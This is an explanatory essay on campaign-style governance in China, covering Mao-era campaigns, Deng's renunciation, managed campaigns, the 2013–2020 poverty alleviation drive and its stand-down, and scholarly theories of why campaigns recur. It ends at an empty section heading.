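# Campaign-style governance in China, and whether AI safety would get lasting investment or short campaigns

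## What is a campaign in Chinese politics, and how did it outlive Mao?

Campaign-style governance is the practice, common in the People's Republic of China, of temporarily setting aside ordinary administration so that officials can concentrate on one goal. The Chinese Communist Party developed the method in its rural base areas in the 1930s and 1940s. After taking power in 1949, it used campaigns to redistribute land, teach people to read, dig irrigation canals and hunt political enemies. Mao Zedong, who led the party until his death in 1976, relied on campaigns so heavily that his successors publicly gave them up, but they kept running them against crime, poverty and corruption, among other things. The same party-state now regulates artificial intelligence, so this habit is relevant to whether China's attention to AI safety would be steady or come in bursts.

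### The party-state and its officials

China is run by two parallel hierarchies, the party's and the government's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), they interlock from the capital down to small towns, and the party leader outranks the government leader at every level. A provincial party secretary outranks the governor, for example, and a city party secretary the mayor. The party's top bodies are the Central Committee, with 205 members, and its seven-man Politburo Standing Committee, which makes the main decisions. The State Council, China's cabinet, handles administration. Orders pass from the centre through provinces, cities, counties and townships to the villages.

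An official in either hierarchy is called a cadre. The party's Organization Department recruits and trains cadres and assigns them to posts across the whole system. Voters cannot remove a county party secretary, and a party commission oversees the courts. Cadres therefore answer to their superiors, who decide their careers. Political scientists call this upward accountability. Cadres obey very quickly when the leadership makes clear what it will judge them on, but they also report the results that determine whether they are promoted or ruined.

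### What counts as a campaign

In 1976, the political scientist Gordon Bennett defined a *yundong*, or mass campaign, as "a government-sponsored effort to storm and eventually overwhelm strong but vulnerable barriers" to socialism, a definition the Harvard scholar Elizabeth Perry quotes in *From Mass Campaigns to Managed Campaigns*. In Bennett's account, a campaign works by arousing intense popular commitment. Its target has to be "strong but vulnerable", meaning that everyday administration cannot shift it but a concentrated push might.

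The government sponsorship matters too, because the Chinese term is also often translated as "mass movement", which suggests protest. Li (2013), in *Mass Movements and Rural Governance in Communist China, 1945-1976*, points out that a social movement in the Western sense usually starts among people at the bottom of society who want something from the authorities. The authorities started the Chinese kind, and villagers were not free to stay out. Organizers also rewarded enthusiasm. In the land reform of the late 1940s, villagers who stood up and denounced landlords got a larger share of the confiscated goods than those who kept quiet.

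Charles Cell, in a 1977 book that Perry summarizes, sorted Mao's campaigns into three types. Economic campaigns, such as the irrigation drive of 1957–58, aimed at production and construction. Ideological campaigns tried to change what people believed, as in the 1963 drive to emulate Lei Feng, a dead soldier the party held up as a model of selflessness. Struggle campaigns targeted enemies, such as the "counterrevolutionaries" of 1950–53, of whom the state killed at least 700,000. The types overlapped in practice, as when land reform redistributed property and destroyed a class of people in the same meetings.

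Scholars disagree on how many campaigns there were. Perry quotes a 1969 estimate of over one hundred since 1949, while Li cites a count of more than 60 nationwide political movements from 1949 to 1976. Campaigns are hard to count partly because almost any policy in China comes with slogans and targets. Three working criteria help distinguish them. Leaders raise a single priority above the others and set a deadline for it. Temporary organizations, such as work teams of officials from elsewhere, take over from the standing ones. The campaign eventually demobilizes, and the extra people, money and pressure go away.

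The remaining criterion, the suspension of routines, does the most harm. Sun Liping, a sociologist at Tsinghua University, described it in an essay that the China Media Project translated after WeChat took it down in early 2018. Sun recalled that local governments seeking outside investment gave investment quotas to the Communist Youth League, the Women's Federation and the family-planning office, and that the heads of those bodies could lose their jobs if they missed the quotas.

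A five-year plan is an ordinary policy by these criteria, because although it has an end date, it covers the whole economy and works through the ministries. Birth planning is harder to classify. Tyrene White titled her history of it *China's Longest Campaign*, and local officials enforced it by campaign methods. But it lasted for decades and had its own permanent offices, so it was probably a standing policy that included campaigns.

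### The Great Leap Forward

The Great Leap Forward, the campaign that did most to discredit the method, began in May 1958. It was an attempt to industrialize the country and collectivize rural life at great speed. The leadership included in it a twelve-year programme for the countryside that Mao had drafted in late 1955, with ambitious goals for grain, irrigation, roads, housing and health. Peasants went into people's communes, large units that farmed collectively. In the resulting famine, Perry writes, several tens of millions starved. Estimates run from about 17 million deaths to 45 million.

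Bad policy explains a good deal of this, but the campaign form made it worse by corrupting the information that anyone could have acted on. Sun describes a bidding war among officials, in which an ambitious cadre had to finish a task in one day if a neighbouring county finished it in three. Officials inflated harvest reports for the same reason. A cadre who reported the true yield looked like a laggard beside one who doubled it, and nobody outside the hierarchy could check. Perry adds that many of the urban cadres whom the party had sent to the villages reportedly pushed the Leap's policies with special zeal, hoping that a show of radicalism would get them home sooner. The state set its grain collections by the reported harvest, so inflated reports led it to take more of the grain that villages actually had.

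Nobody corrected the figures, though the system had managed a similar correction only a few years before. Li describes how, in late 1954 and early 1955, peasants slaughtered or dumped their livestock rather than hand it over to the new cooperatives. The price of draught animals in north China fell by between a third and a half. Mao called it a revolt of the productive forces, and the centre told the provinces to stop, shrink or consolidate. Zhejiang cut its cooperatives from 53,144 to 37,507. In that episode the bad news reached the leadership through markets, where cadres could not alter it, and the leadership was willing to hear it.

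In the summer of 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Great Leap Forward. Mao purged him and launched a drive against "Right deviation" that punished more than 3 million party members. Deng Xiaoping, who later led the country, said in a 1980 speech that democratic life in the party and state gradually stopped functioning normally after the party leadership attacked the opponents of "rash advance" in 1958 and the supposed rightists in 1959. Officials who knew the figures were false had now seen what happened to people who said so. In 1960, with the famine at its height, the national legislature formally adopted Mao's agricultural programme.

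### Did mass campaigns ever work?

Foreign scholars who studied the campaigns while Mao was alive, or soon after, judged them more favourably than later scholars have. Bennett thought they helped economic development more than they harmed it. Cell found economic campaigns did better than the other two types. Thomas Bernstein, who studied the programme that sent millions of urban young people to live in villages, judged it inefficient but "undoubtedly" of some benefit to farming.

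Michel Oksenberg disagreed. His 1969 dissertation on the irrigation drive of 1957–58 concluded, according to Perry, that on balance the drive "retarded the development of China's water resources." Oksenberg blamed the campaign style itself, which had degraded the reporting system and taught officials to despise technical expertise. Yet irrigation is just the sort of project a campaign ought to suit, since digging canals takes a great deal of unskilled labour in one season.

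Perry is not fully persuaded. She grants that cheaper ways of doing the work surely existed, but still calls the achievement impressive, citing reports that China brought more than 16.5 million additional *mou* (about 1.1 million hectares) under irrigation between 1958 and 1960. That figure is hard to rely on, because it covers the years when false reporting was at its worst. It also doesn't show what the same labour would have achieved with engineers in charge. Cell's favourable average has a similar weakness, because it makes an exception of the Great Leap Forward, the largest economic campaign of all. Oksenberg's judgement seems better supported, at least on irrigation. There is less evidence for a general verdict on Mao's economic campaigns, some of which were much smaller and less frantic.

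### Deng's renunciation

The formal break came in December 1978, at a Central Committee meeting that historians treat as the start of China's reform era. In its communiqué (republished in Beijing Review, 2009), the committee declared the mass movement against the "Gang of Four" (Mao's radical allies, by then under arrest) essentially complete and shifted the party's work to economic modernization. The committee also abolished the special groups that had investigated cadres without any supervision, and in the communiqué it promised stable laws and strict enforcement. Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary in 1987, remembered the meeting as resolving that there would be no more mass campaigns.

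Deng's reasoning in the 1980 speech was that no mass movement had ever changed people's thinking without patient persuasion, or reformed an institution without solid, systematic work. But he left room for exceptions by saying that reforming a socialist society was different in principle from cracking down on counter-revolutionaries during the revolution.

He used something like that gap within three years. In *Crack Down On Crime*, Deng (1983) told the heads of the Ministry of Public Security in July 1983 that the leadership had decided against any more "political movements". In the same passage, he told every large and medium-sized city to organize several campaigns against crime over the next three years. He also wanted to mobilize the public. He conceded that some criminals would hear the publicity and escape, but said the police could catch them in the second campaign. According to Wikipedia's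 *1983 "Strike Hard" Anti-crime Campaign*, the drive lasted three years and five months, police arrested 1.772 million people, and courts sentenced 24,000 to death.

Perry dates Deng's instruction to "rely on the masses, but do not launch campaigns" to 1978, but her footnote cites page 44 of the third volume of *Deng Xiaoping Selected Works*, the page where his 1983 talk on crime begins. If the footnote is right, Deng's best-known renunciation of campaigns comes from the talk in which he ordered a new round of them.

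### Perry's managed campaigns

Perry argues that leaders kept the methods of campaigns but dropped the name, and that most scholars missed this because they were looking for the old form. They took the renunciation of campaigns at face value. Engineers were replacing revolutionaries in the leadership, and it seemed natural that bureaucratic routine would replace mobilization. Some regretted the change. Minxin Pei, for example, argued in 2006 that the party had lost its capacity to mobilize people and was governing less effectively as a result.

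Her most direct evidence comes from inside the leadership. In September 1988, a central meeting was held to address rising prices and panic buying. According to the diary of Li Peng, then premier, someone proposed that they "undertake a campaign without announcing it as a campaign," and the mood in the hall immediately turned tense. Li Peng took on the job, and a few days later he had a plan for price inspections that used the old campaign vocabulary of "keypoints" and "breakthroughs" and encouraged the public to inform on offenders.

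Her main case is the programme to build a "New Socialist Countryside", which the party announced in October 2005. It offered villages roads, water projects, free compulsory schooling and cooperative medical care. Officials avoided the word *yundong* and spoke of "activities" and "actions", but they ran the programme much like earlier campaigns. The city of Xuzhou sent 3,078 work teams, with 6,763 party members in total, into its villages. Between April 2006 and January 2007, every county party secretary and county head in China, more than 5,300 people, had to attend a week of training on the programme. The central leadership had not required such training since Mao.

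Perry calls this a managed campaign. It differs from Mao's in several ways:

| | Mass campaign | Managed campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Ordinary people, alongside local cadres and sometimes against them | Mainly grassroots cadres; villagers are less willing recruits |
| Conflict | Class struggle against named enemies | "Struggle" in the sense of effort; leaders disavow violence |
| Promise | Rapid transformation | A long-term task |
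| Models to copy | Politically correct Chinese ones, such as the collective farm at Dazhai | Almost anything that works, including South Korea's village programme of the 1970s |
| Local variation | Little | More; the city of Ruijin listed eighteen kinds of model village |

As in Mao's time, leaders still wanted to jolt a sluggish bureaucracy, and they still relied on propaganda, slogans and model sites. They also still used coercion. In Wen county, Henan, party leaders ordered thousands of officials, teachers and medical staff back to their home villages to pull up crops in front of houses and along roads in the name of beautification. The leaders also threatened to cut the welfare payments of poor families who objected. Cadres in poor areas were again prone to inventing results, and officials picked prosperous villages as test sites because success there was easier to display. The *Yan'an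 Daily* warned that some places were showing signs of "conducting a mass campaign".

Perry makes a strong case for continuity of method because she can trace specific practices back to the Mao era. It is less clear whether the countryside programme was a campaign by the stricter criteria. It had a single banner, work teams and thousands of cadres pulled away from their desks, but its goals ranged from sewage to morals and its leaders expected it to take many years. Pei is also partly right, since Perry concedes that villagers no longer respond as they did, so the party can mobilize its own officials much more reliably than the public.

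Campaigns today go by several names. The most common is the special action (*zhuanxiang xingdong*), a short enforcement drive by one or more agencies. One example is Operation Fox Hunt, which began in 2014 and sent police after corruption suspects who had fled abroad. A "tough battle" (*gongjianzhan*) is larger and longer and usually has a measurable goal. The 2015–2021 drive to end extreme rural poverty was one. Crime crackdowns descend directly from the 1983 campaign. Sun noticed that during the crackdown on organized crime launched in 2018, some provinces told every prosecutor's office under them to handle at least one gang case that year, regardless of whether its district had a gang.

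## How is a campaign run, from the first order to the stand-down?

China's drive to end extreme rural poverty went through every stage of a managed campaign, including a stand-down that took five years. Targeted poverty alleviation, as the programme was called, began in 2013. In late 2015 the leadership escalated it into a "tough battle" with a 2020 deadline, and on 25 February 2021 party leader Xi Jinping declared victory. According to a government white paper reprinted by China Daily, 98.99 million people, 128,000 villages and 832 counties had left poverty.

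China's poverty alleviation programme resembled a campaign more than ordinary welfare policy, according to *How Targeted Poverty Alleviation Has Changed the Structure of Rural Governance* (2020), an essay in the Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng*. Poor areas had to arrange the rest of their economic and social policy around the single goal of reducing poverty.

### The promise and the deadline

For three decades, the surest way for a local official to win promotion had been economic growth. The central government wanted a bigger economy, and local officials chased GDP to please it (The Diplomat, 2023). This arrangement lifted hundreds of millions of people out of destitution but left nearly 100 million behind, many of them in places where growth was hardest to produce. A county secretary who wanted promotion had little reason to spend money on a remote hamlet.

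Xi changed what superiors would judge officials on. At the 2017 party congress, he called ending poverty a "solemn promise" by the party. The deadline was already set, because the party had pledged to build a "moderately prosperous society" by 2020. When Covid-19 gave officials a good excuse for delay in early 2020, Xi told them the deadline was "non-negotiable".

According to the white paper, he also made more than 50 inspection trips, chaired seven seminars on poverty and, in each of the last five years, reviewed the results of the annual evaluation. His involvement mattered because cadres answer to their superiors. Chinese leaders announce many priorities, and officials have to guess which ones will affect their careers. A leader who reviews the evaluation results every year removes most of that guesswork. But his personal commitment also gave everyone below him a reason not to report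 failure.

### Signed pledges and frozen posts

The next step was to make particular people answerable. The leaders of 22 provinces and equivalent units in central and western China signed pledges to the Central Committee, according to the white paper *Poverty Alleviation* (2021). Party secretaries of cities, counties, townships and villages were then made responsible in turn. The centre coordinated, the provinces took overall charge, and cities and counties did the work. Each area with poor people drew up a timetable, and where poverty was worst, relieving it had to come before every other economic and social task.

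The leadership required party secretaries and county heads in the campaign areas to stay in their posts until the campaign ended. Chinese county leaders change jobs often, so a pledge would have meant little if the person who signed it could move on before the deadline. An ambitious leader could also start a showy project and leave a successor to deal with the consequences. The rule tied leaders' careers to the result more tightly than a bonus could have. It presumably also made them eager to get their counties certified as soon as possible, whether or not the work was finished.

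### Finding the poor

Officials then had to find out who was poor. A household applied for registration, and the village discussed the application and posted the result for neighbours to see. Each higher level of administration then evaluated the application in turn. Income counted most, though officials also looked at housing, schooling and health. Whole villages went through a similar procedure: the village committee applied, the township reviewed and published the application, and the county checked it.

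Officials entered every registered person in a national database, along with why their household was poor and what it needed. According to the white paper, China had never before identified its poor individually. Officials were supposed to keep correcting the list by removing people registered by mistake and adding those they had missed.

The diagnosis was meant to decide the treatment. The white paper groups the remedies under five heads:

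- work, through local industries and jobs
- relocation, for people living where nobody could make a decent living
- payments to people whose income fell because of environmental protection
- better schooling
- a subsistence allowance, for those who could not escape poverty by their own efforts

To come off the list, a household needed a higher income and also had to meet the "two assurances and three guarantees": enough food and clothing, plus access to compulsory education, basic medical care and safe housing. This gave officials something visible to work on, since an inspector can see whether a roof leaks more easily than verify what a farmer earned last year. By the official count, the state helped 7.9 million poor households rebuild dilapidated homes, and in 2017 it raised the average subsidy from 8,500 to 14,000 yuan.

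Public posting was a sensible safeguard, because neighbours know who owns a tractor. But the village cadres who organized the discussion might favour a cousin, and applicants had to live alongside them afterwards. The checks at higher levels were partly meant to catch such favouritism.

### Work teams, partners and money

Even with lists and pledges, the work still fell to village governments that had often failed at it for years. So the party sent in work teams, whose members live in or near a village until the task is done. A team's leader often served as the village's "first secretary", a party post above the local secretary. The first teams arrived in 2013, and a national programme of first secretaries followed in May 2015. By the end of that year, every registered village had a team and every poor household had a named contact official.

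By official count, the state had sent out 255,000 teams and more than 3 million officials by the end of 2020, on top of nearly 2 million township officials and several million village cadres already in place. If all the teams went to the 128,000 registered villages, each village received about two teams and 23 officials over eight years, so the teams must have rotated. The officials were on loan from other duties, and their home agencies had to manage without them.

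The centre also paired rich eastern provinces with poor western ones, and the eastern provinces sent their partners money, staff and companies. In two counties that researchers studied, county and township leaders preferred to court large enterprises. A large company appeals to an official with a deadline because a single deal can bring a factory and several dozen jobs. The investment brought profits and jobs, but in the villages those leaders had chosen, small businesses and ordinary villagers had little real involvement.

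The government singled out 14 large poor regions, which contained 680 counties and 240 million people. In *Evaluating the Impact of China's Fourth Round of Poverty Alleviation Program* (2024), Huang and You, two economists at Peking University, put the allocation for these regions from 2012 to 2019 at 813.6 billion yuan, or about $126 billion. This is their figure, not an official total for the campaign.

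The official figures for the very poorest areas, which include Tibet, southern Xinjiang and parts of Sichuan, Yunnan and Gansu, show how much of the money came from outside the ordinary budget:

| Source of help for the poorest areas | Official figure or rule |
|---|---|
| State budget, 2018–2020 | 72.2 billion yuan |
| Sale of construction-land quotas to other provinces, from 2018 | 190 billion yuan for 41,200 hectares |
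| Bank lending | More tolerance of bad personal loans; no counter-guarantee required |
| Stock market | Immediate approval for qualified companies applying to list |

The land sales raised more than two and a half times as much as the budget provided. China limits how much farmland each area may build on, so a poor county with spare quota could sell it to a crowded, wealthy one. The other two rows are exemptions from financial rules. For the campaign, regulators tolerated more bad loans than usual and let companies list on the stock exchange without waiting their turn. The government set these rules aside openly, as official policy.

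### Checking the results

Since a cadre's future depended on the numbers, someone else had to check them. The centre evaluated the provinces every year and sent inspection tours. It also used third parties, mostly teams of university researchers, to interview households and compare the answers with the files. Party discipline inspectors pursued officials who broke the rules on relief work. From 2020 to 2021, a national survey covered the 22 provinces and equivalent units and focused on whether the reported results were real.

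Officials had faced no such outside check during the Great Leap Forward, but now strangers could turn up at a farmhouse with questionnaires. But the checkers still worked for the state that had promised success. They could catch a county that cheated, but it is harder to imagine them telling Xi in the winter of 2020 that the country had missed its target.

### What the campaign did to the bureaucracy

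Zeng (2020), in *Managed Campaign and Bureaucratic Institutions in China*, uses the poverty programme to examine how a managed campaign changes the way a bureaucracy operates. Zeng argues that it is too simple to treat campaigns and bureaucracy as opposites, where any gain for one is a loss for the other. The official record suggests that the campaign weakened some features of the bureaucracy and strengthened others.

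This campaign disrupted the division of labour most. A modern civil service depends on people doing the jobs they trained for, and the campaign sent millions of them to villages to do other work. It also disrupted normal personnel management, because county leaders could not move to other posts, and made the rules in banking, land and finance less consistent.

But record-keeping improved a good deal. The state gained its first database of poor households, with each household's address and the recorded cause of its poverty. Supervision tightened because every level of government had signed for its share and expected inspections. The lowest tier, which had often been a few underpaid villagers, got outside staff and regular attention from higher levels. A bureaucracy can keep using these improvements after a campaign ends, which helps explain why the stand-down after 2020 was so gradual.

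Chen (2021), in *Campaigns, Bureaucratic Cooperation, and State Performance in China*, sorts bureaucrats' responses to a campaign into four types, according to how much incentive and how much pressure it puts on them. The types are substantive cooperation, in which officials do the work; performative cooperation, in which they put on a show of it; overzealous implementation, in which they push a policy further than it should go; and inertia. Chen draws the examples from campaigns on land expropriation, poverty relief, village mergers and moral education. Poverty relief appears to be the example of performative cooperation.

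That would be awkward for the official account, but both can be true. A drive with 3 million seconded officials must have included both real work and faked results, and a single village could easily have had a real new road and an invented chicken farm. Chen's more useful point is that performance depends on how officials choose to respond, so leaders cannot guarantee a good result by raising the pressure, and past some level more pressure may only make officials better at faking results.

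### Costs

The household files that made targeting possible also had to be filled in, updated and defended to inspectors. In early 2026 Luo Xinkang, who runs the party and government office of a township in Guangxi, a region in the south-west, described the old way of working as a thousand hammers above and a single nail below. He meant demands of every kind from higher levels, including poverty relief, which would probably have burdened townships with poor villages more than most.

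The leadership has more or less conceded the problem. In its annual rural policy paper, the No. 1 Document, it told officials in January 2026 to cut pointless formalities, avoid uniform orders and stop each level from adding to the targets it receives. It also told higher agencies not to borrow staff from counties and townships, as a general rule, and ordered strict punishment for faking results, favouring friends and relatives, and skimming or diverting rural funds. These orders suggest that such practices occur, but it is much harder to say how common they were during the campaign itself.

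Some help did not last after the helper left. A contact official can bring a household cooking oil, arrange a photograph and leave the family about as poor as before. Business projects could also fail if the official who found the buyer moved on. The 2026 document includes instructions to revive inefficient and idle assets left over from assistance projects, and to sort existing local industries into those worth strengthening, upgrading, reviving or changing. It also includes a warning against everyone rushing into the same line of business, a common result when hundreds of counties need an industry by the same date.

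The campaign may also have reduced support for people outside its target group. In the regions it covered, the share of rural residents receiving *dibao*, the minimum-income allowance, rose during and after the campaign, while the share of urban residents receiving it fell. Local governments with fixed welfare budgets may have moved money towards the people they would be judged on, though rising urban incomes could also explain part of the urban decline.

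### High risk and high reward

Kristen Looney, a political scientist, asked when the benefits of rural campaigns outweigh such drawbacks. Her 2020 book compares Taiwan, South Korea and China, and argues that campaigns produced much of the rural modernization in East Asia that earlier scholars had credited to technocrats and land reform. Teets, Gold and colleagues (2021) describe and dispute her argument in *Kristen E. Looney's Mobilizing for Development*.

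For Looney, a campaign is a way around obstacles that normal politics cannot shift, such as local bosses who like things as they are. It can bring bigger changes to more places in less time than institutions can. But she thinks it works only under a narrow set of conditions:

1. The goal has to be development and not extraction, meaning that the state is putting resources into the villages and not taking them out.
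2. The central government has to be able to control local officials.
3. Farmers need organizations of their own, with links to the state and enough independence to resist negligent or overzealous cadres.

Taiwan met these conditions best, largely thanks to its farmers' associations, and had the best results. South Korea came second and China last. Where the third condition is missing, local officials face heavy pressure from above and no resistance from below, so they either fake compliance or overdo it. This is why the same method can bring both rapid improvement and serious damage.

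The book's evidence on China comes from the New Socialist Countryside, which was also Perry's main case. Jessica Teets, a reviewer, doubts that this was a campaign and contrasts it with poverty alleviation, which was shorter and mobilized work teams. Perry's figures for Xuzhou count against the second part of that contrast, since they show thousands of work teams there. Teets also finds Looney's third condition less well supported than the others, because the book doesn't show a clear case of a campaign going wrong and farmers correcting it.

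Poverty alleviation easily met the first condition. Its pledges, frozen posts and surveys also went a long way towards meeting the second, probably further than any rural programme since Mao. It did less well on the third. The white paper describes villagers' councils and poverty relief councils that discussed local decisions, and public review of the household lists gave villagers some say over who received help. But the councils worked under the leadership of the village party branch, and villagers could not set the target or refuse the campaign. By Looney's argument, central inspection therefore had to fill the role that independent farmers' associations played in Taiwan. Teets expected Xi to do little better than his predecessors in rural development as long as that remained true. The campaign reached its official target, which suggests that strong supervision can partly make up for missing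 participation, at least when the goal is specific enough to inspect.

Teets warns that officials may return to "normal" politics as soon as a campaign ends, and that its gains are unlikely to last without permanent institutions, grassroots support and continued monitoring from the centre.

### Standing down after 2020

The Chinese leadership shared that worry. At the end of 2020, before Xi declared victory, it set a five-year transition to consolidate the results, according to Xinhua's *SHIELD behind China's safeguards against poverty relapse* (2025). Assistance would continue from 2021 to 2025 under the broader policy of "rural revitalization", and officials would watch for households at risk of falling back into poverty.

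Large-scale aid continued during the transition. Eight eastern provinces gave their ten western partners more than 110 billion yuan, and companies invested over 750 billion yuan there, according to China Daily's *China reports poverty fight gains, income growth* (2026), which covers a State Council report to the national legislature. More than 30 million formerly poor people had jobs in each of the five years. Over 4 million had found work in "public welfare positions", which the government creates for people who struggle to find other jobs, so their wages depend on the programme continuing.

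The report also gave average rural income in the 832 counties as 18,627 yuan in 2025, up from 12,588 yuan in 2020. The white paper had given 12,588 yuan as the 2020 income of "the rural poor". The two descriptions cannot both be right, and an average for whole counties seems more likely. If so, the figure includes many people who were never on the list, and we can learn little from it about the people on it.

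When the transition ended in December 2025, the leadership chose normalization (*changtaihua*), the official term for making a campaign's measures permanent. Wang Sangui, who heads a poverty research institute at Renmin University, expected institutionalized support to replace campaign-style relief. Lasting prosperity "cannot rely on extraordinary measures," he said in *Targeted aid averts relapse into poverty*, an article from China's international poverty reduction centre (IPRCC). The No. 1 Document for 2026 then set out what officials called "regular targeted assistance". China Daily (2026) described 2026 as the year long-term support began.

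In the budget report of March 2026, the Ministry of Finance (2026) reclassified the transition subsidies as "regular assistance funds" and set them at 177 billion yuan for the year, around $26 billion. Taken together, the budget and the No. 1 Document show what happened to the main parts of the campaign:

| Part of the campaign | Position from 2026 | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Dropped | The goal is now to prevent any large-scale return to poverty, with no end date |
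| Central subsidy | Renamed | Total to stay broadly stable, mainly for local industry and jobs |
| Resident work teams | Kept | The leadership will revise how it selects and manages them |
| Monitoring of at-risk households | Kept | Villages and townships watch for trouble and share data with the welfare system |
| Original list of poor households | Shrinking | Officials reassess each household; those able to cope leave, and those likely to fall back keep their help |
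| Pairing of regions | Kept | Cooperation between east and west extends to new fields; central agencies get some new partner counties |
| Spending rules for counties | Loosened | Counties can fit their own contribution, and the share they spend on industry, to local needs |

So the campaign only partly demobilized. The deadline is gone, and poverty relief no longer takes priority over everything else, since it is now one section of a general rural policy, but the money and the teams remain. Other agencies are writing the new arrangement into their own rules. In February 2026 the central bank and three other departments issued a guideline on regular lending to vulnerable groups, according to Xinhua's *China to establish regular financial support mechanism for rural revitalization* (2026). In July the Chongqing Municipal Government (2026) included regular assistance in its rural plan, which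 runs to 2030.

However, total central transfers to local governments rise by 2.2 per cent in 2026, so a fund that stays level will make up a slightly smaller share of them. Its share is already only 1.7 per cent. The fund has not had the sharp cut that usually marks the end of a campaign, but a slow decline would be easy to miss.

The remaining problems also suit a campaign less well. When the State Council's report reached the legislature in August 2026, members questioned ministers about pensions, rural ageing and the future of poverty-relief industries, according to Xinhua's *China vows to consolidate poverty alleviation gains, advance rural revitalization* (2026). A work team can get a road built or a roof mended before an inspection, but keeping an elderly farmer out of poverty for twenty years takes a pension. The 2026 budget raised the minimum pension for rural and non-working urban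 residents by 20 yuan a month, or about three dollars.

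## Why does a state with so large a bureaucracy keep suspending its routines?

China has had a centrally appointed bureaucracy since 221 BC, and today's is so large that the poverty campaign could borrow millions of officials from it. The state also has permanent offices for most of the problems that campaigns tackle, such as pollution and crime. Scholars disagree about why leaders so often suspend these offices' routines instead of telling them to do their jobs properly. Some blame the size of the country, while others blame the party's revolutionary past, weak law enforcement or the leaders' own interests.

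### The sorcery scare of 1768

The most developed theory comes from Xueguang Zhou, a sociologist at Stanford University. His *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China* starts with an episode that the historian Philip Kuhn reconstructed from the imperial archives. In March 1768, people in southern China began accusing travelling strangers of stealing souls by sorcery. Local officials investigated, recognized that some suspects had confessed under coercion, and concluded that the incidents were isolated and had no political meaning.

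Officials then had to decide whether to report the incidents to their superiors. An official who passed on every rumour would seem to lack judgement, but one who kept quiet might later be accused of hiding a crisis from the throne. Many kept quiet. When the Qianlong Emperor learned of the incidents, he believed that the sorcery was a disguised rebellion and that the officials' silence was a cover-up. He issued stern decrees, punished officials who had held back, and ordered the whole bureaucracy to hunt for ringleaders. Officials set aside their own judgement and joined the hunt. By November it was clear that there was no conspiracy, so the emperor called off the search and punished a few senior officials as scapegoats.

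For Zhou, the episode shows how a ruler loses control of information. One governor-general in 1768 was responsible for more than 70 million people, over twice the population of France at the time, and the emperor learned about them only through several layers of officials who had reasons to edit what they reported. The problem persists. Zhou's *The Logic of Governance in China* compares governing the country today to governing a Europe with twice as many people under one central authority. It cites the economists Preston McAfee and John McMillan, who argued that an organization's losses grow faster than its size because a longer chain of command leaves more people with private information they can use to bargain with their superiors.

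Beijing can respond by moving decisions and money upwards, but then the counties and townships, which know most about local problems, lose the means to solve them. If Beijing hands decisions and money back, local governments drift away from central policy, or the centre suspects that they do. Zhou thinks any balance between central control and local problem-solving is temporary.

Routine control also takes a lot of work, because someone has to define each task, coordinate the departments, inspect the work and reward it. Economists call these burdens transaction costs, and Zhou argues that when they climb too high, leaders look for another way to run things. A campaign replaces many competing instructions with a single one and raises the penalty for ignoring it. For several months before and during the 2008 Beijing Olympics, for example, the province where Zhou did fieldwork stationed provincial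 officials in every township in the areas around the capital to keep order, and the county stationed its own officials in every village.

Large organizations everywhere have such problems, but most leaders cannot suspend the rules at will. In the German sociologist Max Weber's model of bureaucracy, rules restrain officials but also protect them, since a clerk can resist an improper order by citing the regulation. Upward accountability gives Chinese officials much less of this protection, so they are cautious until they know what a superior wants. The emperor could override procedure because he ruled as the son of heaven. Zhou argues that the Communist Party inherited this arbitrary power, justifies it by claiming to understand the laws of history, and exercises it through its own hierarchy alongside the government's.

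The theory gives three occasions for a campaign:

- a disaster that ordinary procedures cannot handle
- a crisis that exposes failings inside the bureaucracy
- a change of policy for which the existing offices are badly suited

It also explains why leaders end campaigns. Officials use them to settle scores and pursue their own interests, and they go too far. The Qianlong Emperor complained that whenever he was strict in one or two cases, all his officials rushed to be strict. Leaders therefore return to routine administration before they lose control of the campaign.

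The soulstealing case is good evidence that a suspicious ruler can set off a campaign, but it doesn't show that campaigns repair a failing bureaucracy. The local officials had been right, so routine administration was working, even though the emperor had stopped trusting it. His campaign then made official information less reliable, as the Great Leap Forward did two centuries later.

A state doesn't have to be large to run campaigns either. Zhou himself points out that South Korea has about the same area as Jiangsu province and two-thirds of its population. Yet South Korea ran a village campaign in the 1970s that Chinese planners later studied. A long chain of command probably makes campaigns more tempting, but a determined leader of a small state can want one too.

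### A revolutionary inheritance

The sociologist Feng Shizheng, as summarized in Ouyang's *论基层运动型治理* ("On Grassroots Campaign-Style Governance," 2014), attributes this to the kind of regime that took power in 1949. Feng calls China a revolutionary regime of moral instruction. Its leaders believe they have a mission to remake society and base their right to rule on having exceptional gifts for doing so. They therefore have to keep producing exceptional results, and the party's organization lets them override institutions, routines and professional boundaries to do this.

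Feng also explains why no campaign can last indefinitely. Officials replace the original goal with their own, and politics overrides expertise, so campaigns have to alternate with ordinary administration. In the long run, he expected the regime's revolutionary aura to fade and campaigns to become milder and rarer until they died out.

Feng published this in 2011, the year before Xi Jinping became party leader. Campaigns have certainly become milder since the killings of the early 1950s, but the poverty drive and the crackdowns on crime and corruption make it much harder to argue that they are dying out. Zhou thinks they have become more frequent, and expects them to lose force as officials get used to them. Feng's account also starts too late to cover 1768. But it does explain why the Mao era had so many more campaigns than a large country with poor information seems to need, which Zhou's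 account leaves vague.

Heilmann and Perry's *Embracing Uncertainty* also looks to the revolution for an explanation, but more to its working habits than its sense of mission. The Communists spent almost thirty years fighting from a weaker position, often in remote areas, and survived through speed, surprise and improvisation. Heilmann and Perry argue that they carried this "guerrilla policy style" into government. Leaders in this tradition set the strategic goal and leave the methods to local officials. They avoid binding commitments, test ideas in practice before trusting them, and launch campaigns only when conditions are favourable. Heilmann and Perry call this "push-and-seize" and contrast it with the "anticipate-and-regulate" approach of constitutional governments, whose laws are meant to make the future predictable.

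Their best evidence is a comparison with the Soviet Union and its allies, which had much the same institutions as China: a Leninist party, a planned economy and a central propaganda apparatus. After Stalin, leaders there tried to consolidate the system and improve it gradually, while Mao kept disrupting his. Institutions alone cannot explain that difference. The contrast is less clear for particular methods, though, since the Chinese work team had Soviet precursors, among them the shock brigades and the urban workers whom Stalin sent to collectivize the villages.

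It is less clear how the style outlasted the generation that fought in the revolution. By Heilmann and Perry's account, that generation dominated politics until at least the early 1990s, and later leaders came up through an established bureaucracy. The theory also fits local experiments better than the poverty campaign, which had a national database, standard criteria and annual evaluations. Heilmann and Perry warn that the style lets leaders pursue one goal while ignoring side effects that take years to appear. *Explaining Policy Failure in China*, a later article on failed policy experiments, finds this way of governing less robust in complex and ambiguous sectors.

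### Campaigns as ordinary work

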